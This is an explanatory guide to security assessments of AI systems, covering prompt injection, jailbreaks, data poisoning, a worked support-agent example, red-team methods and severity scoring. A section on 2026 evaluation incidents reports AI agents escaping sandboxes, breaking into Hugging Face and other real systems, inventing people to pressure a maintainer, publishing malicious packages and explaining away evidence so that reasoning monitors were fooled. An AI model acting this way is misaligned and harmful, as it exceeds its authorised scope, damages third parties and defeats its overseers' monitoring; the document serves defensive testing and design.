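# Using security assessments to design controls and tests for AI systems

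## What security assessments, controls and tests are for an AI system

A security assessment of an AI system is a planned examination to find weaknesses that an attacker could use and to check whether the system's protections work. Organisations carry one out before a system goes into service, after they change it, and from time to time while it runs. The assessment produces a list of problems, but people still have to decide which ones matter, change the system, and find a way to check a year later that the changes still work. The vocabulary and procedures for this work come largely from information security, whose practitioners developed them for databases, networks and office software.

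### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use to cause harm. Exploitation is an attacker's use of a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone exploits it, and a security assessment is meant to find it before that happens.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security standards that federal agencies follow. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software, so a help desk that resets the password of any caller who sounds convincing has a vulnerability even if its software is faultless. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the reporting of software flaws. Its *Vulnerability* defines the term as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, explicit or implicit. This definition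 suits language models better, because a model that obeys an instruction it finds in a stranger's document violates its owner's implicit policy, even though the model may contain no programming error and the owner may never have written a rule against obeying such instructions.

An assessment produces findings, each of which describes one vulnerability or failed control, with its evidence, cause and severity. A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a permission rule, an alarm on unusual activity, or a requirement that a person approve certain actions. Some failed controls are not vulnerabilities but still belong in the report, such as a log that records events in the wrong time zone but doesn't let an attacker in.

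A security test is a repeatable procedure with a defined pass condition that checks for a vulnerability or exercises a control. A skilled person who tries to prompt a model into misbehaving is assessing it. That work becomes a test once someone writes down the steps, the inputs and the result that counts as a pass, so that a colleague can run it again.

### The assessment cycle

These activities repeat in a cycle. A team plans the assessment, examines the system and reports its findings. The system's owner chooses controls that address the findings and repairs the system, and the team retests it. The owner then monitors the system in use, and a change or a suspicious event triggers another assessment.

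The loop descends from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. Its second revision, from December 2018, has seven steps:

1. Prepare: the organisation assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies what it needs to protect.
2. Categorize: it rates the system and its information by the harm that their loss would cause.
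3. Select: it picks an initial set of controls and adjusts them to the risk.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and documents how they work there.
5. Assess: assessors check whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome.
6. Authorize: a senior official decides whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls are in place, is acceptable.
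7. Monitor: the organisation tracks the controls, changes to the system and new risks for as long as the system runs.

The Assess step already contains most of the loop. The organisation chooses a sufficiently independent assessor, approves a plan, and receives a report of findings and recommendations. The owner makes initial repairs and the assessors re-examine the repaired controls. Unacceptable risks that remain go into a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule of outstanding repairs. Under NIST's rules, assessors add the results of the second examination to the report without altering the original findings. The owner may attach a rebuttal, but that does not change the findings either. This preserves a record of what was wrong, even after it has been fixed.

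The framework puts the choice of controls before the assessment. Work on AI systems often begins instead with a team attacking an existing system and finding that it has no control to stop them. NIST permits this, since an organisation that has finished the Prepare step may take the other steps out of order. The difference matters because an assessor who checks only the selected controls can report no problems in a system that has no defence against a particular attack.

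That worry applies especially to AI. In *SAFE-AI*, a control-selection framework from the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that assessors who take their criteria from conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI. They still change little of the procedure, adding guidance to the Prepare, Select and Assess steps and treating the other four as largely unaffected. In its plans for AI overlays, which are sets of additions and adjustments that fit standard controls to one kind of system, NIST likewise describes its own framework as applicable to any type of information system without modification. It also points out that the security of an AI system is closely tied to the security of the computers and networks it runs on. The procedure therefore carries over to AI, but assessors have to look for different things, and how much they can conclude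 from a result also changes.

### The four parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

Kressel and colleagues divide a system into environment, platform, model and data and, for each threat, ask which controls each part needs. The attack names below mostly follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

The environment is the network, computing power and storage on which the system runs. Attackers get in by the same routes they use against any other system, such as weak access rules or unpatched software. But they may find new targets there, such as a valuable model file, which an intruder with access to storage can copy or quietly corrupt.

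The platform consists of the operating system, the AI software and the application around the model, including the code that assembles the model's input and acts on its output. A typical danger is a compromised component, which is a third-party library, plug-in or ready-made model that contains malicious code or hidden behaviour. The application is also vulnerable if it acts on the model's output without checking it. For example, if it runs any command the model generates, an attacker who can influence the model's output can control the application.

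The model is the program that turns input into predictions, text or decisions. Several attacks work through its input:

- Prompt injection plants instructions in text the model reads, which make it act against its user's or operator's wishes. It is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when a third party leaves them in a web page, document or message that the model will later read.
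- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse.
- Evasion alters an input so that the model misreads it. Researchers have made vision systems take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
- Model extraction uses many carefully chosen queries to learn how a model is built, or to copy what it can do. A related attack recovers the operator's private instructions to the model.

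The data are the examples that developers use to train and tune the model. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples so that the model learns harmful behaviour, which may appear only when the input contains a certain phrase. Training data is hard to protect because developers collect much of it from the open web. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy expired web domains that a published dataset still links to and fill them with new content. An attacker can also poison a finished model and offer it for download, and the hidden behaviour can survive further training. In data extraction, an attacker prompts the model to repeat private text from its training data or from documents it can access.

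This division has a gap because *SAFE-AI* defines data as training and tuning material, which excludes the messages and documents that a model reads during use. Indirect prompt injection uses this kind of text. The text arrives through the platform, affects the model and may cause damage in a separate database or mailbox. It helps to trace this route because a fix at any point on it might stop the attack, and the part that shows a symptom is not always the part to fix.

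### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

A tester who can reproduce a fault in an ordinary program can usually fix it and confirm the fix by repeating the same steps. This check is less reliable for a language model, because the same question can bring different answers. The model normally chooses each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of weighted candidates. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely candidate, but the answers still vary.

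*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces differences between a model's answers to the same prompt to the way servers batch requests. A server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the order affects the sum because computers round at each step. In the company's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Much smaller differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the answers then diverge. Someone who runs the model can engineer the system to prevent this, but a customer who rents access to it can't control who else is using the server.

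The same instability affects attacks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that jailbreaks that had succeeded once often did not succeed consistently. Part of the inconsistency came from the grader, which is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a test attack succeeded. Their graders were language models, which could label the same response harmful once and harmless the next time. A single blocked attack is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

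Attackers can also try far more inputs on a language model than on ordinary software. A date field has few cases worth trying, and the program can reject everything else, whereas a model accepts any text in any language. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who translate a forbidden request into a less common language, encode it, break up its sensitive words or present it as part of a role for the model to play. The model still understands the request, but the new wording no longer resembles the examples from which the model learned to refuse. Blocking one wording does not block the others, and a test suite can only sample them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore caution that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

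Another difficulty is that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers prevent that by sending the command and the user's text separately. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the operator's rules and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, and has to infer which parts to follow.

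Finally, the model may change without its users doing anything. A company that builds on an ordinary software library can keep the old version until it has tested the new one. But according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted models update them without changing the address, and developers have to work out the effects afterwards. Since many applications share a few models, one update can change many applications on the same day.

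Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed one, and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to. Even when the version is fixed, a provider can change the safety filters or standing instructions around the model. No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. The survey covers public documentation and ordinary access, so large customers may have better terms.

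*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a paper about pseudo-science rather than security, reports that xAI's Grok 4 produced scores from 10 to 92 for the same prompt on its public website in October 2025. Two weeks later the scores were between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. A social media post attributed the change to edited instructions, which is plausible, but the post is weak evidence. Through the programming interface, the average score was 24.8 on both occasions, so a team that tested only through that interface would have missed the change.

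An update that improves a model on average can still spoil particular cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six version changes and six benchmarks, and no single measurement taken while the models ran predicted which answers would get worse. The remedy is to run the old cases again. A regression test is a test that a team keeps after a repair and reruns after changes, to show whether the fault has returned. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple statistic for comparing two versions on a stored set of requests:

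$$D = \frac{\text{stored requests whose kind of outcome changed}}{\text{all stored requests}}$$

The kind of outcome is what the system does with a request, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a person. If an update changes the kind of outcome for 12 of 400 stored requests, *D* is 0.03, and someone should read those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. *D* misses any change within one kind of outcome. For example, it doesn't count a request that the system used to answer properly and now answers with another person's address. Teams also need to check the content of answers.

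### An example: the customer-support agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to deal with customer support. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, and this one has three: it can read a customer's ticket, look up customer records and send email. The company rents the model from a provider, which has also tuned it on several thousand of the company's old tickets and replies. The company wrote the standing instructions and the application that connects the model to its tools. Information moves through the system as follows:

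1. A customer submits a ticket through a web form or by email, sometimes with an attachment. **Untrusted text enters here**, because anyone in the world can write a ticket.
2. The application places the company's instructions and the ticket together in one input and sends it to the model.
3. The model asks for a customer record. The application fetches the record from the database and adds it to the model's input. **Untrusted text enters here too**, because customers filled in some of the fields themselves, such as names and delivery notes, perhaps months earlier.
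4. The model writes an email and names the recipient. The application sends it, and information leaves the company.
5. The customer answers. **The answer is untrusted text**, and the application adds it to the ticket, which goes back to the model.

Customers can also influence the model through its tuning data, though more slowly, because they wrote half of every old ticket. When the model handles a case, the only inputs it reads from sources the company controls are the company's own instructions and the record fields that staff or company software fill in.

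The company and the provider split responsibility for the four parts. The company can change its instructions, its application, its database permissions and the tickets it supplies for tuning. It cannot inspect the model's internal parameters or the provider's original training data. Kressel and colleagues call the controls on such rented services hybrid, meaning that the provider supplies part of each control, the customer has to supply the rest, and the two need to establish exactly who supplies what.

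## Planning an assessment: assets, attackers and methods

Assessors find weaknesses only where they look, so the plan affects what they find. A team lists the system's components and permissions, then writes a threat model, sets the scope, chooses methods and agrees on rules for the test. *AI security testing*, a guide from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), puts setting objectives and scope before studying the system. Either order can work, but a team that sets the scope first may have to change it after learning what the system can reach.

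### Components and permissions

For each component, the team records what it can read, what it can change, where it can send information and whose account it uses. In the customer-support agent, the record tool fetches any record the model specifies, using a database account that can read every customer's record, and the email tool accepts any address. Answering a ticket requires only one customer's record and one known address, so both tools can do far more than the job requires. The team can raise this with the developers before anyone attempts an attack.

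The list should also cover parts customers never see, such as the staff accounts that can edit records, the export of old tickets for tuning, the logs, and the company's account with the model provider. These are easy to forget because they don't appear in a diagram of a single conversation.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, what access they might use and what they might be trying to achieve. The support company wants to protect its customers' records. It also wants to protect its email address, because customers would probably trust a fraudulent message sent from that address.

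Suppose one attacker is a stranger who can use only the ticket form. The stranger wants another customer's address and order history, can send as many tickets as the form accepts, and sees only the replies. For the attack to work, the model has to follow instructions in the ticket, the application has to fetch a record that doesn't belong to the ticket's sender, and the email tool has to send it to the stranger. The last two steps depend on ordinary software, so the company can block the attack without relying on the model. The team should test each step separately as well as the whole route. Otherwise a failed attack won't show which step stopped it, and that step may fail on one attempt but succeed on another.

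Another attacker is a contractor with a staff account, who corrects customer records and prepares old tickets for tuning. The contractor can already read the records, but the company logs which ones the account opens and will close the account when the contract ends. If the contractor can make the agent send out data, the access will continue after the contract ends, and the logs will show the agent's activity instead. The contractor could do this by writing in record fields that the company treats as its own text, or by altering the examples used to tune the model. Testers who only send tickets through the web form are unlikely to find either route. To look for them, the team has to read the tuning data, check who can edit which fields, and find out whether the logs record who made each change.

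The threat model should also name the attackers the team has excluded. For example, the company might exclude an intelligence service that breaks into the model provider, because the company could do little to prevent that. Writing down the exclusion keeps people from later mistaking a clean report for evidence of protection against such an attacker.

### Scope and methods

The scope defines what testers may examine. For the support agent, it might include the standing instructions, the application, the three tools, the database permissions and the tuning tickets. It excludes the provider's servers, because the company has no right to attack them. The scope also specifies which versions the team will test. Finally, it specifies whether the team will test the model alone or the whole agent, because a model that won't print a customer's address in a chat window may still pass it to an email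 tool.

The methods then have to fit the threat model. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers to find failures, including unwanted model behaviour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. The testers may need lockpicks to test the doors, but lockpicks could give them away if they are trying to talk their way past employees. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may have a false sense of security. Similarly, a program that sends thousands of jailbreak prompts to the support agent tests part of the stranger's route and none of the contractor's.

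| Method | What it yields for designing controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Document review and interviews | The intended permissions, who is responsible for each part, and dangers the designers overlooked | Differences between the documents and the running system |
| Configuration and dependency scans, which compare settings with rules and components with lists of known flaws | Exact settings to change and components to update | Flaws that nobody has catalogued, and most of what the model does |
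| Automated attack tools, which send many hostile inputs and grade the results | Success rates for each kind of attack, and cases to keep as regression tests | Attacks the tool doesn't include, and damage its grader can't see |
| Penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope | A complete route from entry to harm, with the points where a control could block it | Routes the testers had no time or permission to try |
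| Human red teaming | Unexpected failures, including behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid | How often a failure occurs, because people can make only so many attempts |

The company would learn something different about the record tool from each method. In an interview, the developers might say they meant the application to check whose record it was fetching. A permissions scan would show that the database account can read the whole table. An automated tool might report that 6 of 500 hostile tickets returned someone else's record, and a penetration tester could show that an attacker can then send the data out by email. A human red teamer might discover that the agent refuses a blunt demand but helps a polite customer who claims to have forgotten an account number.

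It makes sense to begin with documents and scans because they are cheap, and a company gains little by paying a penetration tester to find a permission already listed in the design document. Automated tools come next if the company needs quantitative results. Some of these tools now use attacking models trained by reinforcement learning. Skilled people can then work on whatever the tools handle badly.

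### How much access to give testers

In black-box testing, testers send inputs and see only outputs. Grey-box testers also see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each word, and white-box testers can see everything and even train the model further. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that more access reduces false negatives, or dangers that go undetected. They also expect fewer false positives, because testers with more time and context can rerun doubtful results. Their argument draws on earlier studies, current practice and discussions with experts, and it concerns new models, not business applications.

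The argument still applies to the support agent, where the equivalent of white-box access is the source code, the configuration, the logs and an account on a test copy. A tester who reads the code may see within minutes that the application never checks whose record the model has requested. Without the code, the tester could spend a week trying prompts that the model happens to refuse and report no problems, while a real attacker may have months to find the flaw. The code also shows the cause of a failure, which the company needs to know when it chooses a control.

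The main objection is that testers might leak what they learn. A list of ways around the company's defences would be valuable to an attacker, and testers who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of this risk by using precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire, access limited to what each tester needs, logs of what testers open, and confidentiality agreements. Black-box testing is also useful because it can show whether staff notice an attack from outside. A company could start with a few days of black-box testing and then give testers the code.

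### The OWASP manual and outside testers

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, arranges this work into eight phases. It covers models, applications, agents and systems that accept images or sound. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when a draft came out for comment in July:

1. Planning and scoping: the team sets objectives, gathers people with the right skills and agrees rules.
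2. Reconnaissance: testers learn about the system's design and defences. They may infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses requests.
3. Surface mapping: they chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, add known threats to the chart, and turn it into a test plan.
4. Exploitation: they carry out the attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, data poisoning and model extraction.
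5. Persistence and escalation: they check whether an attack can outlast one conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether it can lead to actions the system should not allow.
6. Impact: they establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. Evaluation and reporting: they calculate measures such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a given test.
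8. Remediation: they pair each successful attack with a way to detect it, and keep the attack as a regression test.

Testers can easily overlook the persistence phase when a chatbot forgets each conversation, but an attacker's text can stay in the customer records that the support agent rereads. Testers with white-box access can shorten the reconnaissance phase because they can read in the code much of what they would otherwise have to infer. Following the manual makes the work orderly and repeatable, but it is practitioners' advice and doesn't guarantee that testers will find what matters.

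Many companies need outside help with at least part of this work. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* lists good and bad signs in a vendor, and covers simple chatbots separately from agents that use tools. The support company could ask a vendor how it would show that the agent had looked up the wrong record. If the vendor talks only about offensive replies, its test is probably wrong for this agent.

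Large developers also recruit more widely. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) drew on 39 experts to set out the risks of each kind of access a developer might give outside evaluators. All testers need an engagement letter, a confidentiality agreement and enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They also suggest that the company appoint one person to deal with testers' questions.

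### When a test causes harm

A test of the support agent on the live system could send emails to real customers, show their records to testers or hide genuine tickets among fake ones. After the testers have stopped watching, the agent may still act on hostile text they left in a customer record, and the model may learn from their tickets if these end up in the next tuning set.

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed much more serious cases, in which models acted against real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' task was to break into simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full capabilities.

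The most extensive case began with an OpenAI evaluation run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access. The sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

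In its first account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, disclosed that staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The package service broke down a week later. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

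OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and network controls, and now monitors the reasoning its more capable models write during evaluations that involve tools. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though a known incident is easier to recognise in old records than a new one would be.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting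 harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

It is debatable whether the models broke their instructions. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers found it unsurprising that a model given a hacking task hacked real systems to complete it. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it fair to say that the models had exceeded their authorised scope. The instructions were incomplete. OpenAI (2026) says that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI adds that a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.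 UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most evaluations.

The cases at Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations for AI developers, had a simpler cause. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published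 a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

That search had missed some transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in an Irregular evaluation, again because of a shared name. ComplexDiscovery also traces a disclosure by Meta to Irregular's environments. Irregular paused the evaluations involving OpenAI's models and added safeguards. Anthropic paused its own cybersecurity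 evaluations and now asks every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same precautions.

### Rules of engagement

An ordinary test of a support agent is far less dangerous, since the model keeps its usual safeguards and nobody has told it to break into anything. It needs similar but smaller precautions, which belong in the rules of engagement, a written agreement on who may test what, when and how, and when testing must stop.

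The testers should work on an isolated copy of the agent, filled with invented customer records. The copy should share no database, ticket queue or supporting service with the live system, because a shared service was the way out of OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network control around high-risk code, so that the failure of one doesn't open the whole route. The copy may still differ from the live system in important ways, so the team should compare the two systems' settings and run a few harmless checks on the live one.

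The copy should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. The support agent needs to reach the model provider, and its email tool can deliver to a local mailbox that only the testers read. Someone has to check that the block works, since everyone at Irregular mistakenly believed that it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners to verify the network before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved within its scope. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment that may be false. Invented companies should have web addresses reserved for examples and testing, so that the addresses can't belong to real companies.

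Passwords and keys in the copy should be dummies wherever possible. The agents at OpenAI turned an ordinary shared credential into administrator access. With fake credentials, the team can test whether the agent gives away secrets without exposing real ones, and can set an alarm to go off when anyone tries to use the fakes. The test still needs a real key for the model provider. Anthropic advises keeping that key outside the environment the model can reach.

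A person, or a program given the scope, should monitor the test while it runs. AISI had only general monitoring, which detected the activity after it had happened. Monitors should check actions and network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that relied on reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated as true.

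The stop procedure states who can end the test, which events require them to end it, and how they do so. At OpenAI, people understood where an alert on 27 June came from, but nothing required them to act on it. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For the support agent, a single switch could revoke its keys and hold its outgoing mail. The procedure also needs a rule for restarting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that organisations verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

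Finally, the testers need written permission from the owner of every system in scope. The company can authorise attacks on its own application and database, but not on the model provider, the company's email host or a customer's computer. It should check whether the provider's terms allow attack prompts, and decide in advance whom to tell if real personal data leaks. Permission also doesn't cover a stranger's website that an agent reaches by mistake. CyberScoop reported that after the Hugging Face incident, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

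## Writing and ranking findings

The developers who repair a system often didn't test it. They may read a finding weeks later, and have to reproduce the failure and work out what to change without having seen the attack. Managers also need to know how serious each problem is, because an assessment usually finds more than a company can fix at once.

### What a finding contains

A usable finding records:

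- the affected component and its version, which for an AI system includes the model, its standing instructions and the channel through which testers reached it
- the access an attacker needs, such as a public form or a staff account
- the conditions under which the attack works, such as a particular setting or a fact the attacker has to know
- the number of attempts and the number of successes
- the consequence
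- the root cause
- the control that should have stopped the attack

Reports of flaws in AI systems often omit the model's version. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting these flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, since local laws differ. Most forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to free text. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and a longer form helps the recipient but discourages reporters. An internal team can avoid much of this problem by having its test program fill in the versions and settings.

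Because a language model's responses vary, "it worked" could mean one success in one attempt or one in 200.

Testers also have to decide how generally to describe the failure. A good description names the boundary the attack crossed, such as "text in a ticket can make the agent send one customer's record to someone else". This covers every wording of the attack, and testers can check whether it is still true. "This prompt worked" is too narrow, because a developer can block that wording and leave the attacker free to rephrase it. "The model is vulnerable to prompt injection" is too broad, because it is true of practically every language model and nobody could tell when the company had fixed it.

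A finding's consequences are easy to exaggerate. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied how language models score reports from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. One report showed that a website let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, although the reporter had never claimed this, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. When the researchers put the observed effect, the reporter's claims and the unknown facts into separate fields, the same model scored it 4.2. People also assumed the takeover was possible. The bug bounty platform included it in its published score of 8.1, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 3.5.

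Separate fields are therefore worth using, though the researchers tried them on only four reports. They also found that recording only what testers saw can understate a flaw. If a tester makes a server create an empty file to prove that an attacker can run any command, the danger is the ability to run commands. A finding should state both the observed effect and the capability the attacker gained.

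### The support agent's finding

Suppose testers try the stranger's route from the threat model on an isolated copy of the support agent. They might write up the result like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Text in a ticket can make the agent email one customer's record to someone else |
| Component and version | Support application, release 4.2, with its record and email tools; the provider's dated model version; standing instructions, revision 17 |
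| Attacker's access | The public ticket form, with no account |
| Conditions | The attacker knows another customer's email address, and nobody approves outgoing mail |
| Method | Testers submitted the same ticket 60 times, each time in a new conversation. It contained an ordinary question and some instructions in text that staff cannot see on their screens |
| Result | In 18 of 60 trials, the agent sent the other customer's record to an address outside the company |
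| Result by step | The model requested the record in 31 trials, and the application returned it every time. The model tried to send it in 18 of those trials, and the email tool accepted the address every time |
| Observed consequence | An invented customer's name, address and order history reached the testers' mailbox |
| Capability gained | Reading any customer's record, one at a time, because the database account can read the whole table |
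| Causes | The model obeys text in tickets; the application doesn't tie record access to the ticket's customer; the email tool accepts any recipient |
| Control that should have stopped it | The design document requires a check that the record belongs to the ticket's customer, but nobody built it |
| Not established | Whether the live form limits repeated tickets, and whether staff would notice the outgoing mail |
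| Evidence | The ticket, 60 transcripts and the logs of both tools |

The results for each step are more informative than the total. The attack failed in 42 trials, always because of what the model happened to do and never because the ordinary software stopped it. In 29 of those trials the model never requested the record, and in the other 13 it had the record but didn't send it.

Real agents have had similar flaws. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that researchers at the security company Radware showed an attacker could use an email to steal sensitive information through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's inbox. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

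### Separating the causes

A team can test each suspected cause by asking whether the attack would still work if the company corrected that cause and nothing else.

If the model became better at ignoring instructions in tickets, the attack would succeed less often, perhaps in two trials instead of 18. But another wording could raise that number again, and the application would still return any record the model requested.

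If the application let the model access only the records of the ticket's customer, the model could not obtain anyone else's record, even if it followed the hidden text completely. This works only if the application identifies the customer correctly. Anyone can type another person's email address into a form, so the developers also need to find out how the application matches a ticket to an account.

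If the email tool accepted only addresses on file, the stranger would receive nothing. But an attacker who is also a customer has an address on file and could have the record sent there. Fixing this cause alone would stop the attack the testers ran but not a close variant of it.

No single one of these is the root cause, and if the report lists only the model, the developers will focus on the part of the system they control least. It also helps to ask why the weakness was there. The designers had asked for the ownership check, but nobody built it, and no test would have failed without it. The same thing may have happened elsewhere, so the developers should look for other checks that exist only in the design document.

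The team should keep the route as one finding, since it causes one harm, and link that finding to separate repair tasks for the record tool and the email tool. Counting the route and the two tools as three severe findings would exaggerate the number of dangers.

### How severity scores work

Most ranking schemes combine likelihood (how easily or how often an attack could succeed) with impact (how much harm it would do). In a simple version, the assessor rates each as low, medium or high and looks up the combination in a grid. This is quick, but two people can easily disagree about what "medium" means.

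The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) replaces these broad judgements with narrower ones. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains it. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the choices in version 4.0. Five concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges it requires and whether another person has to do something. Six concern how far the attack harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems it affects. A fixed procedure turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

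FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. Other metrics cover whether attackers are already using the flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. The NVD publishes only base scores, so a company has to add the other metrics itself.

Even base scores vary between scorers. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites a flaw that the NVD scored 8.8 and the security company Snyk scored 5.5. Severity also depends on the scoring scheme. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored threats to language-model systems with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact. OWASP's ratings were usually higher, and six threats were critical under OWASP but none were under CVSS. Most kinds of jailbreak received the same severity level, so the scores gave little help in choosing between them.

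Asking a language model for the score doesn't settle these disagreements. Feng and colleagues tested eight models, none of them recent, on 240 reports whose scores vendors and reporters had agreed on. With prompting alone, the best models chose the right severity level about half the time. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high. The models tended to treat possible harm as actual harm and to assume the worst case when information was missing. Claude Opus 5.5 did the arithmetic correctly in the smaller trial but still invented the account takeover.

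### Scoring the support agent's finding

Several of the CVSS choices are easy here. The attacker works over the internet, needs no privileges and doesn't need anyone at the company to click on anything. The agent leaks data but doesn't change it or stop working. Two choices are open to argument.

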